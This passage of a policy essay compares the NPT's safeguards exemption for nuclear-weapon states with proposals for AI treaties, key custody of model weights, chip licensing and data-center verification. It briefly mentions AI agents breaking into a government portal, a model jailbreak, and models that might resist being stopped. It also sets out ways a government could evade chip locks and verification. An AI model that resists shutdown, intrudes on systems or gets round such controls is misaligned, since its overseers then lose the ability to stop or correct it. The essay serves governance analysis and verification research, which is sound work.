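All five nuclear-weapon states eventually signed what the IAEA calls voluntary offer agreements. In *Voluntary Offer Agreement*, Britain's nuclear regulator, the ONR, says these were meant to relieve other countries' fear of commercial disadvantage, the same reason Johnson gave. The American and British agreements are broader in scope than those of France, Russia and China.

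The original British agreement, which included Euratom, the European body that inspects civil nuclear material, took effect on 14 August 1978, according to the European Commission's *Draft Council Decision Approving the "Subsidiary Arrangements"* (1979). IAEA's *Texte de l'Accord du 18 novembre 1977 entre les Etats-Unis d'Amérique* (1981) confirms the American date. China's agreement took effect on 18 September 1989, according to IAEA's *Accord du 20 septembre 1988 entre la République populaire de Chine* (1989). The table's last column uses the IAEA's figures for 2022, as reproduced in Hiroshima for Global Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to NWS and Non-Parties to the NPT* (2024).

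| State | In force | What it offers | What it may withdraw | Under safeguards in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1978; replaced after Britain left Euratom | Civil facilities and material | Facilities and material, for national-security reasons | An enrichment plant and two storage sites |
| United States | 1980 | All facilities without direct national-security significance | Facilities and material, by its own decision | One storage site |
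| France | 1981 | Civil material that France selects | Material, as the agreement provides | A fuel plant, a reprocessing plant and an enrichment plant |
| Russia | 1985 | Civil facilities that Russia selects | Material, as the agreement provides | One storage site |
| China | 1989 | Civil facilities that China selects | Material, as the agreement provides | A power reactor and an enrichment plant |

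Offering more facilities for safeguards does not lead to more inspections. The United States offers all its civilian facilities, yet only one, a storage site, was under safeguards in 2022. China had more under safeguards that year, though it offers far fewer. The five nuclear-weapon states together had ten facilities under safeguards, while India, which never joined the treaty and has its own agreement with the IAEA, had 16.

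These figures understate the oversight in France, where Euratom inspects all facilities with civil nuclear material. They also don't show how often inspectors visited, because the IAEA does not publish the number of inspections in nuclear-weapon states. For 2022, the IAEA reported that no material was withdrawn from the selected facilities in France, Russia and Britain, but it did not give that assurance for the United States or China. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that, two years later, the IAEA could still conclude only that the selected material in the five states had stayed in peaceful use or had left safeguards as the agreements allow.

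### The national-security exclusion

In the 1990s the IAEA's members negotiated stronger inspections, set out in a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts an Additional Protocol gives inspectors more information about its nuclear work and lets them visit more places, including some where it has declared no nuclear material. By mid-2025, 144 states had one in force, according to IAEA (2025).

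The United States signed its version on 12 June 1998. The text follows the model closely but adds a clause, Article 1.b, that lets the country keep inspectors away from anything of direct national-security significance. In the *Findings* of a 2006 law, now in the U.S. Code, Congress stated that the United States will allow no inspection of such locations, activities or information and will make no declaration about them. It therefore does not have to tell the IAEA that such a site exists, whereas a duty to declare the site would at least reveal its location.

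*International Safeguards*, by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian nuclear plants, says that the exclusion also covers locations and information "associated with" secret activities, and that it applies to the older voluntary offer agreement as well as the protocol. An ordinary office could qualify if its files revealed something about a weapons plant. The United States decides for itself what the exclusion covers, since the IAEA can hardly judge a claim about a place it has no right to see.

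American officials also prepared for inspections of sites near the boundary. According to *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), the protocol came with an arrangement describing some, but not all, of the measures the United States would use to protect sensitive information and limit what inspectors could see. The IAEA therefore knew in advance that it might face restrictions the arrangement didn't describe.

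The United States still accepted more than the other four. Its protocol provides for the extra visits on much the same terms as in non-nuclear-weapon states, and it was the first nuclear-weapon state to host one. The French and British protocols limit them somewhat, and the Chinese and Russian ones don't provide for them. A government can also leave out the national-security exclusion where it sees no need for it. The NRC notes that the United States has a separate safeguards agreement for its Caribbean territories without the exclusion.

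### Why the IAEA inspects so little

Inspection in the nuclear-weapon states has been very limited for most of the treaty's life. The nuclear analyst Mark Hibbs attributes this mainly to cost in *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy* (Arms Control Wonk, 2013). Inspections are expensive, and inspecting one more plant in a country that may lawfully make bombs usually adds little or nothing to anyone's security.

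Suppose a nuclear-weapon state has 20 civilian reactors and two military ones. If the IAEA inspects one civilian reactor, it can confirm that the plutonium from that reactor has not gone into weapons. The state can still take plutonium for weapons from the other 19, or make as much as it wants in the two military reactors, without breaking the treaty. Inspecting all 20 would be more useful, because it would show that the civilian program was not supplying the military one. Inspections would be most valuable if the state had also agreed to stop making material for weapons, because inspectors could then check whether it was keeping that promise.

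In 1993 President Clinton proposed a treaty to stop the production of fissile material for weapons, and several estimates of what inspections would cost followed. The IAEA calculated internally that safeguards on all civilian nuclear activities in the nuclear-weapon states would cost more than twice its annual safeguards budget. In 1996 the US government's Brookhaven National Laboratory counted about 875 locations to inspect in those five states and India, Pakistan and Israel. They would need 35,000 person-days of inspection a year, more than four times the 8,200 that the IAEA's existing work required. People in Vienna told Hibbs in 2013 that the cost might be about three times the safeguards budget, perhaps over $300 million a year.

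These estimates are old and cover a larger task than Johnson's offer involved, and Hibbs notes that newer methods could make inspections cheaper. The sum is also small compared with the tens of billions of dollars that the United States alone spends on its nuclear forces each year. Cost is therefore a better explanation for why the IAEA has not asked for more inspections than for why the five nuclear-weapon states have not paid for them. When Mohamed ElBaradei ran the IAEA, from 1997 to 2009, its policy was to add safeguards in these states only for a specific benefit or if a member state would pay.

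Some of the inspections that do take place have little to do with the voluntary offers' original purpose and happen because a government or customer wanted them for its own reasons. The United States paid the IAEA to watch it dilute highly enriched uranium into a form unsuitable for bombs. China has safeguards on one of two enrichment plants that Russia supplied, because Russia made that a condition of the sale. Some commercial contracts require safeguards on plutonium in France and Britain.

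### Attempts to narrow the exemption

Other states have kept asking for more equal treatment. At the NPT's 2010 Review Conference, one of the meetings held about every five years, the parties agreed by consensus on Action 30, which calls for "the wider application of safeguards" to peaceful facilities in the nuclear-weapon states. Any expansion would come under the existing voluntary agreements, be as economical as possible and take the IAEA's resources into account. Action 30 would make full safeguards and Additional Protocols universal only after "the complete elimination of nuclear weapons", so the nuclear-weapon states could accept it without promising any extra inspections.

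At an IAEA board meeting in June 2013, one governor urged all five nuclear-weapon states to offer more of their facilities for inspection, especially enrichment and reprocessing plants. The same month, the board could not agree on the IAEA's budget for the next year. In 2023 the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, demanded that the five accept the full safeguards required of everyone else. Hibbs thinks most non-nuclear-weapon states care much more about disarmament than about unequal inspections. If he is right, opening more American reactors would not have satisfied them.

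The 2026 Review Conference ended in New York on 22 May without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. Its president cited several disagreements but singled out a sentence stating that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the United States insisted on criticism of Iran, which Iran rejected, and that Iran wanted the document to condemn American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded facilities. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, points out that the draft would have reaffirmed the consensus decisions of 2010. Those decisions include Action 30. The 2010 wording still stands, but the treaty's 191 parties have not agreed on anything stronger since.

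The dispute over Iran overshadowed a change that bears more directly on the exemption. An early draft included the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely in 1995 did not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that the final version dropped this principle, along with other strong language on disarmament. Flatoff and Kimball describe the five working together to remove specific commitments, even while they quarreled about each other's arsenals. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned afterwards that if the five neglected their side of the bargain, they should not assume others would keep theirs. The next conference is in 2031.

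### What inspectors cannot do

Safeguards let the IAEA observe and account for nuclear material but give it no power to stop a state from using it. The methods the NRC lists include reviewing records, measuring material, and monitoring with cameras and unattended instruments. An IAEA seal on a container of plutonium is meant to show whether someone has opened it and is not strong enough to keep anyone out. The operator of a safeguarded reactor can start it without a code or signature from the IAEA.

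This is also true in non-nuclear-weapon states. If a government there moves plutonium from a store to a weapons laboratory, inspectors may see the move on camera or find the material missing at the next count. The IAEA can then report the state to the UN Security Council, where other governments decide what to do. The system makes a secret diversion likely to be detected early enough for others to respond, and that risk discourages governments from trying.

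At the 2026 conference, the United States accused Iran of refusing the IAEA access and information, but the IAEA could not force its way in or shut the plants down. Two governments, not the IAEA, attacked Iran's facilities, using their own armed forces.

A holder of AI keys might have four powers: to permit, deny, recover and observe. Safeguards give the IAEA only the power to observe, so the nuclear-weapon states won an exemption from compulsory observation. The treaty gave the IAEA no control over whether any country's reactors could run, so the nuclear-weapon states needed no exemption from such control.

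## Is the NPT a good precedent for exempting the most capable AI states?

The NPT is a fair precedent for a treaty that only tries to stop frontier AI from spreading to more countries, but a poor one for a treaty meant to prevent accidents with the most advanced models, because those accidents would most likely happen in the exempt countries. It is also not a precedent for letting outsiders hold keys to models, since its inspectors have never controlled any country's reactors.

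### The case for an exemption

A negotiator who wanted to exempt the United States and China could argue as follows. Neither country would sign a treaty that threatened its position, and a frontier AI treaty without them would be close to useless. An unequal treaty that both supported could still keep the most dangerous models away from dozens of other governments. Inspecting the two leaders would add little, because everyone knows they have frontier models and the treaty would let them keep building more.

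The nuclear record partly supports this argument. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them now. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) says observers generally give the NPT some of the credit. However, India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs outside the treaty, and North Korea left it. If the other countries had insisted on equal duties in 1968, the United States and the Soviet Union would probably have refused to sign. The countries without bombs also gained from the unequal treaty, because a government is safer if inspectors can show that its neighbor is not building a bomb, even if nobody inspects American weapons plants.

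The argument for exempting the leading AI states depends on them refusing equal terms, but the NPT's exemption did not guarantee that nuclear-armed states would join. France and China qualified for it from the start, yet both stayed out of the treaty until 1992, 22 years after it took effect.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The leading powers have also joined a treaty that gave them no special status. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, every party gives up chemical weapons and must destroy any it owns. Russia and the United States declared by far the largest stockpiles, about 40,000 and 28,000 tonnes. Both missed their deadlines, but Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile under international inspection in 2017, and the United States did the same in 2023.

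Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any party that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection, which takes place at short notice. *Information About the Convention*, a guide from India's national authority for the treaty, says these inspections can happen in any member state, so the United States and Russia are not formally exempt.

Congress created some protection in the law that carries out the convention in the United States. The US Code's *National security exception* (2019) lets the president refuse an inspection of any American facility if he determines that it may threaten national security. A chemical company has no such right, because the Code makes it illegal to willfully obstruct an authorized inspection. Every inspection also needs permission from the US National Authority, the government office responsible for the treaty. If the president objects to a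 particular inspector, the Code forbids any court to review the decision.

The convention contains no such right of refusal, although it lets a host government hide secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. Nobody requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so the American exception went untested. A leading AI state could similarly sign a treaty with the same terms for every country, then pass a law that let its president refuse inspections. This would cause less offense than demanding a special status. But other countries could pass the same law, and governments would be most tempted to use it at the sites that looked most suspicious.

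Leading powers have accepted equal rules before, in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that does not show they would accept them for frontier models. The United States and Russia could accept equal treatment because chemical weapons had become much less useful to them and both kept their nuclear weapons. American officials who think AI will decide the contest with China are unlikely to see a frontier model as something they can do without.

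### When inspecting a leader is worthwhile

Inspecting the nuclear-weapon states became more worthwhile once they had made promises about their own weapons. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit theirs, each let in the other's inspectors.

In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles. Scher and colleagues describe how inspectors could keep a constant watch outside certain former missile factories for 13 years. The inspectors could weigh vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, and sometimes x-ray them, but could not enter the factory. Under START I, which limited each country to 6,000 deployed warheads, the two sides carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years. They also shared almost all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights.

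The United States and the Soviet Union were exempt from compulsory IAEA inspection, yet they let each other's inspectors in. Each could offer the other a limit on its own missiles, which the IAEA could not. An AI treaty could copy both arrangements by exempting the United States and China from inspection by an international agency while they inspected each other. Nuclear history supports this combination better than it supports a plain exemption. But other countries would have to rely on what the two rivals chose to tell them, and the inspections would last only as long as both rivals wanted them. American and Russian inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its part in the treaty in 2023 before they had resumed.

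### Where an AI accident would happen

The NPT's value as a precedent depends on what an AI treaty is meant to prevent. If the main danger is that more governments or criminals will get models that can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, every new owner adds to the danger. A treaty that limited the number of owners to two would then do a lot of good, much as the NPT did by limiting the number of nuclear states.

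The other danger is that developers could lose control of a model, which might then pursue goals they never intended and resist being stopped. This is most likely to happen with the newest and most capable models, which the exempt states would be building. The OpenAI agents that broke into an Australian government portal in 2026 came from a company in the United States, a country that any exemption would cover.

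Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worry about an extreme form of this second danger. They believe artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, could kill everyone no matter who built it. They want a stronger commitment than the NPT's, because a treaty that slowed the spread of superintelligence but allowed one country to build it would have failed completely.

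They are campaigning for a halt, and many researchers think the danger is smaller, but the worry is still common in the field. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of the respondents, all researchers at leading AI conferences, saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at everything.

A defender of the exemption could reply that the NPT also left the worst danger with the exempt states. The disaster people feared most in 1968 was a war between the United States and the Soviet Union, and nothing in the treaty prevented one. But the threat of retaliation gave each government a strong reason not to start that war. Such a threat does much less to prevent accidents, because they aren't deliberate.

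Exempting the most capable AI states would leave little for the treaty to restrict. The exemption would have to cover both the United States and China, because neither would sign a treaty that exempted only the other. The countries still bound by the rules would be those that build few or no frontier models.

### Why a fixed date would not work

The NPT's cutoff date had already passed when the treaty opened for signature, so no country could rush to build a bomb in time. The date has lasted because very few countries have built one since.

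A cutoff date like the NPT's would become outdated much faster for AI. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, they thought a developer elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years. A treaty that listed the leaders of 2026 might therefore have the wrong list by 2029. It would still exempt a country that had fallen behind, and it would hold a new leader to rules meant for followers.

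Matching an old frontier model also takes less computation every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. By their figures, 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need 20 years to train a leading model that takes 10²⁵ operations. If the trend continued for four years, reaching the same ability would take 81 times fewer operations, and the same chips could do it in about three months. The trend may not last, and frontier developers would have more capable models by then. But nothing similar has happened with nuclear bombs, which still need several kilograms of plutonium or a larger amount of highly enriched uranium.

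Instead of using a fixed date, the treaty could exempt, for example, any country whose best model was less than a year behind the world's best. That would keep the list of exempt countries accurate, but it would also reward racing. A government 14 months behind could escape inspections by speeding up, which would give it a reason to spend less on safety. A past date avoids that incentive but would soon exempt the wrong countries, so negotiators would have to choose between the two problems.

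### One product, owned by a company

The American and British offers of 1967 depended on distinguishing civilian nuclear plants from military ones. Power reactors mostly use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while bombs typically use about 90%, and inspectors can measure the difference. A frontier model can't be divided this way because the same weights can serve a hospital and an army, so a government that exempted everything with military significance could exempt the whole model.

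Frontier models also differ from the American bombs that the NPT exempted because they belong mostly to companies, which sell access to them around the world, while the bombs belonged to the government, which could not sell them. Exempting the United States would therefore also give OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a commercial advantage. A French AI company would have a stronger complaint than West Germany's reactor builders had in 1967, because the exemption would cover the product it was competing against.

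Private owners would also lobby against inspection. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, recalls in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that American drug companies opposed a 1990s plan to verify the ban on biological weapons because they feared it would expose their trade secrets.

On the other hand, inspection is in some ways more normal for private companies. Scher and colleagues note that the US government keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and that American slaughterhouses cannot operate without a government inspector on site. Companies that accept inspectors from their own government might resist foreign ones, but they could hardly claim that their work is impossible to supervise.

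### The NPT never gave anyone custody

NPT inspectors only observe, so the nuclear-weapon states never needed an exemption from anything more intrusive. This is the biggest problem with using the treaty as a precedent for exempting leading AI states from outside custody of their models.

Suppose a treaty required outside key custody for every country except the United States and China. Japan could object that the NPT requires far less of it. Japan admits inspectors under the NPT but starts its own reactors, whereas the new treaty would make it get a foreigner's permission to start its own model. An American negotiator who cited the NPT to justify the American exemption would therefore give Japan a good reason to refuse custody too. A treaty modeled on the NPT would require countries without frontier models to accept inspection, but it would not require any country to accept custody.

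Suppliers have the closest thing to a power of denial in the nuclear system. A country that sells reactor fuel can stop selling it, as the United States can stop selling advanced chips. This affects future purchases, and a customer can look for another seller, whereas a custodian could stop a model already in place.

Supporters of custody can argue that AI needs stricter safeguards than nuclear material. If inspectors find that plutonium is missing, other governments may have weeks or months before the thief has a working bomb. Someone who decrypts a model's weights can start using them almost at once, so detecting the theft afterwards may be too late. Observation might be enough for a ban on training, which takes a long time on thousands of chips. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to check that nobody is creating a new model than that nobody is misusing an existing one. This is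 a serious reason to consider custody, but it depends on how AI differs from nuclear material, so the NPT can't be a precedent for it.

### Exempting military uses instead of states

Recent AI laws have exempted certain activities, whichever country carries them out. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national-security purposes. The exemption covers Luxembourg's army as well as France's. The act does apply to a system sold for both military and civilian use.

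*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) calls the Council of Europe's AI convention the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The Council is a human-rights organization of 46 countries, separate from the EU. The convention doesn't cover national defense, and it lets each party exclude activities that protect its national security, as long as those activities respect international law.

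These exemptions are easier to defend than a list of favored states, because every country has the same rights and nobody has to decide who the leaders are. The exemptions still help the leaders most, since a right to use frontier models freely in war is worth more to a country that builds them.

Military exemptions would also be much harder to police in a treaty that limited what models could do. If the treaty exempted two countries by name, everyone would know where its rules didn't apply, but if it exempted all military work, any member could move a forbidden project to an army base and refuse to discuss it. The European laws can work despite this problem because they are mainly meant to protect people from harmful products and abuses of their rights, not to reassure rival governments about each other's armies.

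### How proposed AI treaties treat the leaders

Researchers who have drafted AI treaties mostly want the leading states to obey the same basic rules as everyone else. They disagree more about who should control the treaty's institutions.

Belfield uses the NPT's name for his proposed "Secure Chips Agreement", but the agreement would not exempt the most capable states from safeguards. Members would sell the most advanced AI chips only to countries that met an international agency's safeguards, and would have to meet those safeguards themselves. This would apply to the United States and the other countries at the center of the chip industry: Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Countries that make chips would still be privileged, since they could cut off the others. Belfield expects that China would probably be outside the agency and unable to buy. American export controls already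 deny China these chips, though, and his plan would offer it a way to get them by accepting verified safeguards.

He admits that critics could say the agreement divides countries in the same unfair way as the NPT. He says Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which import many chips, might resent it. The agreement would also encourage smuggling, domestic chip industries and ways to train models with fewer chips.

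The MIRI draft would ban all training runs above 10²⁴ operations. That is slightly less than it took to train some leading models of 2025, so the United States would give up its lead, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. The draft also gives the United States and China powers that no other member would have. They would be the first members of an executive council that acts only by consensus. Challenge inspections need the council's approval, so either country could block one on its own soil. The council could also switch off a country's chips remotely if it could not verify how they were being used. The United States and China could each veto a shutdown of their own chips, but France could not.

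The draft binds the leading states more tightly than the NPT does in one respect. Medium-sized training runs, between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, so a Chinese inspector could stop an American company from starting one. Scher and colleagues say the two countries need this special role because no agreement would work without them, and they would allow the council to add members later. They also suggest lighter checks at military data centers to make the treaty more acceptable, but warn that other countries might find this unfair.

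*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the dangers of superintelligence. The draft contains much of the same text but shares power more widely. Its council would have 15 members, with five seats reserved for the permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France). A simple majority could approve a challenge inspection. The United States would probably like this version even less, because it could lose a vote on whether inspectors visited an American data center. The draft's rules on delay are more lenient, though. If the agency did not answer a request for a medium-sized training run within 30 days, the run could go ahead unless the agency had asked for more time.

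Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty that would ideally cover both civilian and military models. Developers whose training runs exceed a certain size would need to pass audits, and governments would have to pause any model the auditors found too dangerous. They say the treaty would need the United States and China to be effective, but they offer neither an exemption. They also reject an exemption for an international research laboratory. Some other plans they review would allow the largest training runs only in such a laboratory, an arrangement closer to the Baruch Plan than to the NPT.

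Their treaty might still constrain the leading AI states less than it seems to. They note that a government's AI safety institute may be able to examine the most sensitive parts of a model only if the developer is in the same country. Other countries would then have to accept the institute's results, so American officials would do much of the checking of American models.

| Proposal | Who must follow the rules | Who gets special treatment |
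|---|---|---|
| Belfield | Chip suppliers and the countries that buy from them | Suppliers, which can cut off buyers |
| Scher and colleagues | Every member | The United States and China, through vetoes on the council |
| If Anyone Builds It | Every member | Five countries with reserved seats but no veto |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Every member, ideally including its military | Nobody |

All four proposals come from researchers who worry about frontier AI itself, and the two drafts on superintelligence would make no sense if they exempted the countries most likely to build it. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence of what governments would accept. American or Chinese diplomats might start with a very different draft.

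### What unequal treaties cost

Critics of a treaty with two classes of members expect the lower class to resent the unequal terms, comply less willingly and try to reach the upper class. The NPT's history offers some support for each of these expectations.

Indian officials have called the NPT "nuclear apartheid". In 2008 the Brazilian government announced that it would accept no further restrictions under the treaty until the nuclear-weapon states made progress on disarmament, and it has not adopted the IAEA's Additional Protocol. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a new treaty banning nuclear weapons for everyone, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. India's experience suggests that a country can gain by acquiring nuclear weapons. Ten years after India's 1998 nuclear tests, the main nuclear suppliers agreed to trade with it, although it was still outside the NPT.

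Resentment of the NPT's unequal rules has not destroyed the treaty. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal, and in 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely despite decades of complaints. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined in 1991 as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Iraq and Libya secretly broke the rules, but they wanted weapons because of their enemies and ambitions, and more inspections in the United States would hardly have changed their minds. States also cheat on treaties that apply the same rules to every member. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and inspectors later concluded that its air force had used chemical weapons after joining.

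A 1922 treaty on warships fared worse than the NPT. The leading naval powers agreed to limit their fleets and scrap dozens of large ships, but Japan was allowed only three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States or Britain. Many Japanese officers considered this humiliating, and in 1934 Japan announced that it was withdrawing. The ratio was not the only cause, since Japan also planned to expand in Asia. Still, the case suggests that unequal terms are most dangerous when they disadvantage a strong country that expects to catch up, as China does in AI.

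The NPT also worked partly because of benefits that an AI treaty might lack. West Germany, Japan and South Korea could forgo nuclear weapons partly because the United States promised to defend them. Countries without frontier models would need something comparable, and the researchers mostly suggest access to chips or to the benefits of AI. Scholefield and colleagues cite evidence that international treaties have worked better when they dealt with trade or finance and included enforcement, which supports such an offer. But the offer would be hard to believe after the American order of June 2026, which cut off even close allies. A country that gave up building its own models under an unequal treaty would want a guarantee of access that Washington and Beijing could not cancel so easily.

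## Could key custody be designed so that a leading state would accept it?

Designers could answer each of the main objections to key custody, but mostly by reducing the custodian's power. The design that a leading state would accept most easily would therefore reassure its rivals least. Checks that don't require outsiders to hold a key look more promising, but they wouldn't enable anyone to stop a state that breaks its promises.

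### A share that nobody can do without

Engineers could make the key by combining two secret numbers. The home state would hold one, and a rival and a neutral country would each hold a copy of the other. The two foreign holders could not rebuild the key and read the model without the home state, because they would both have the same number. The home state would need help from only one of them.

This protects the weights well and makes a shutdown less likely, since both foreign holders would have to refuse. But if the rival and the neutral country both objected to a war, they could still stop the home state from restarting its model.

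A stronger protection could come from the rules for updating FlexHEG chips. A new set of rules needs every approving government's signature, so a home state that is an approver can block any new restriction aimed at it. The old rules still expire, but Aarne and Petrie consider letting a single approver's signature extend them. A home state with that right could keep its chips running under the old rules for as long as it liked. Outsiders could then no longer stop the model, though they could still refuse to loosen the rules.

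A dishonest government could abuse this right by publicly signing a stricter update, then secretly extending the old rules and using them in some of its data centers. Chips can report which version they are running, but the government could claim that any that failed to report had been lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each government's signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign two conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research.

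Longer licenses are a simpler remedy, but they mainly help with accidents. Petrie recommends licenses that last for days, which gives the parties time to restore a broken connection by satellite or carry the messages by hand on storage devices. A custodian that wanted to stop the model could still do so by waiting for the license to expire.

### Approvals that nobody can take back

Another way to remove the fear of a shutdown is to make some approvals permanent. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could always allow a workload that particular authorities had once approved, such as answering requests with a model they had confirmed was safe. A hospital that used the model would never need to have the approval renewed.

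A custodian that permanently approved a model would give up the power to act on dangers it discovered later. If a foreign custodian had permanently approved Anthropic's Fable 5 and then learned of its jailbreak, it could only have asked the United States to act.

Permanent approval of one model also doesn't guarantee approval of the next. Suppose the custodians approve a model in January and refuse all its successors. The home state can use the January model forever, but this would only slow the loss of its lead, since a rival outside the arrangement may have a better model by the following year.

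Negotiators would also have to decide what counts as the same model. If an approval covers one exact file of weights, the developer needs a new approval whenever it retrains the model to fix a flaw. If the approval also covers later versions, the developer could use it to introduce a much more capable model.

Aarne and Petrie also consider limiting the veto to chips used for research and development. Chips that serve the public would fall back on a fixed set of basic rules if their approvals expired, so a dispute could delay the next model without interrupting services such as tax offices. But they expect major states would still reject an arrangement that could keep them out of frontier research indefinitely. They also think the basic rules would be very hard to build into early versions of the hardware.

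A more radical option is a ratchet, which allows the rules to become looser but never stricter. A state would know when it signed the worst that outsiders could ever do to it. But nobody could add a restriction when new evidence of danger appeared, or make users install a repair they didn't want. The original rules would therefore have to be strict, which would make them harder for a leading state to accept.

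### Military sites with a ceiling on computing power

A treaty could preserve secrecy and freedom of use by exempting a fixed number of military chips from licensing. The exempt sites would not have to send the messages that licenses require. Petrie estimates that each license renewal sends out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers, which may worry operators of data centers that are kept off the internet. A rigged chip could hide several pages of secret text in those numbers.

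Rivals would want proof that the military had no more chips than it declared. Aarne and Petrie point out that a cap on total computing power needs no special processors, because tracking the chip supply would be enough. Suppose factories have delivered a million chips to a country whose military ceiling is 50,000. If inspectors find 930,000 at civilian sites, 70,000 remain, and the government has to explain the 20,000 above the ceiling. Inspectors could discover this gap without entering a military base.

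Some of those 20,000 chips might really have been lost. Aarne and Petrie suggest refusing licenses only to chips that have gone missing. An honest government would keep the use of every chip it still had, and a government that was hiding chips could not use them unless it had broken the locks.

Counting is easiest for the largest sites. The notes to *Article V Chip Consolidation* (If Anyone Builds It), part of a draft treaty on superintelligence, say that intelligence agencies probably already know where the large AI data centers are. For smaller ones, counting would depend more on each government's own checks.

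The outsiders would have no control over anything below the ceiling, and the ceiling would restrict ability less each year. If the computation needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling by a factor of three a year, then two years from now 50,000 chips could do what takes 450,000 today. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the ceiling to maintain the same restriction.

Limiting the speed of connections between groups of chips could let the military use its models but not train much better ones. Chips that train a model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, whereas chips that answer requests mostly receive and send text. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of about 128 chips, with fast connections within each group (perhaps 400 gigabits a second) and very slow ones between groups (perhaps 1 megabit a second).

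For a model the size of Llama 3 405B, one full exchange of training updates, about 810 gigabytes, would take 16 seconds over the fast connection and 75 days over the slow one. Compressing the updates to one bit per weight would cut the 75 days to just under five, but a training run needs a great many exchanges.

Inspectors can check the cables and switches without seeing the weights, but they need cameras and surprise visits, which a military base would probably refuse. The method suits civilian data centers better. It could also ease another military worry there, because if the treaty collapsed, a state could replace the networking equipment and use its civilian chips at full strength, whereas licensed chips would stop working. Scher and Thiergart note that this is also a weakness, because a government that changed its mind could break the agreement quickly.

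### Rivals with shares in each other's keys

The complaint about unequal terms would be weaker if the United States and China each held a share of the key to the other's models, because neither could then accuse the other of escaping the rules. Each would also have a reason to answer requests promptly and keep its equipment working, since its own models would depend on the other's goodwill.

The drawback is that each state gives power over its best model to the country it trusts least, and has only the threat of retaliation to protect itself.

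A joint license could offer more protection. The chips in both countries could be built to accept only a single message, signed by both governments, that renewed everyone's licenses at once. If China refused to sign, its own models would stop too. This would prevent a one-sided shutdown as long as both locks worked, but a state that had secretly broken its own lock could refuse to sign and keep its models running while the other state's stopped.

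Aarne and Petrie describe a narrower veto that would cover only training runs that push the frontier, or large new uses of existing models. Today's systems would keep running during any dispute. This veto is harder to build than one over all computing, because it has to distinguish training runs that push the frontier from those that don't.

A leading state could also let other states use its model instead of giving them a veto over it. It would send the encrypted model to protected chips abroad, where another government could run it privately but not extract the weights. The leading state could charge a market price, but it could not take the model back.

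Permanent access would be valuable to countries that fear being cut off. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%. It warns that countries relying on imported models risk losing service, and calls for mid-sized powers to build a frontier model together. A guarantee of access that Washington could not cancel might make that project less urgent. The United States would lose its exclusive use of the model, but no foreigner could switch it off.

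History gives little reason to expect leading states to accept a veto over new models, even an equal one. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. A permanent right to run older models might be a partial substitute, but a poor one for a state that believes the newest model will decide a war.

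### Checking without a power to block

Outsiders can also check a data center without holding any key to it. If they find a violation, their governments have to decide how to respond. When asked about pausing dangerous AI development, Vice President JD Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) quotes his answer as a reason to develop verification. To satisfy him, an agreement would have to produce evidence about Chinese data centers, which checks could provide but custody of American models would not.

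MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes how such evidence might be collected. Devices on the network cables record what the machines were working on. The data center commits to these records before it knows which ones the inspectors will choose, so it can't rewrite them later. The inspectors then pick some at random, and several different computers repeat the work to check whether the results match. The overview treats the recordings as confidential because they contain business secrets and customers' data.

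Random checks are much better at catching long violations than short ones. If inspectors examine one record in a hundred, they have a 95% chance of sampling at least one record from a forbidden training run that leaves 300. If someone misuses the model briefly and leaves only ten records, the chance is just under 10%. Verification therefore suits a limit on training better than a ban on particular requests.

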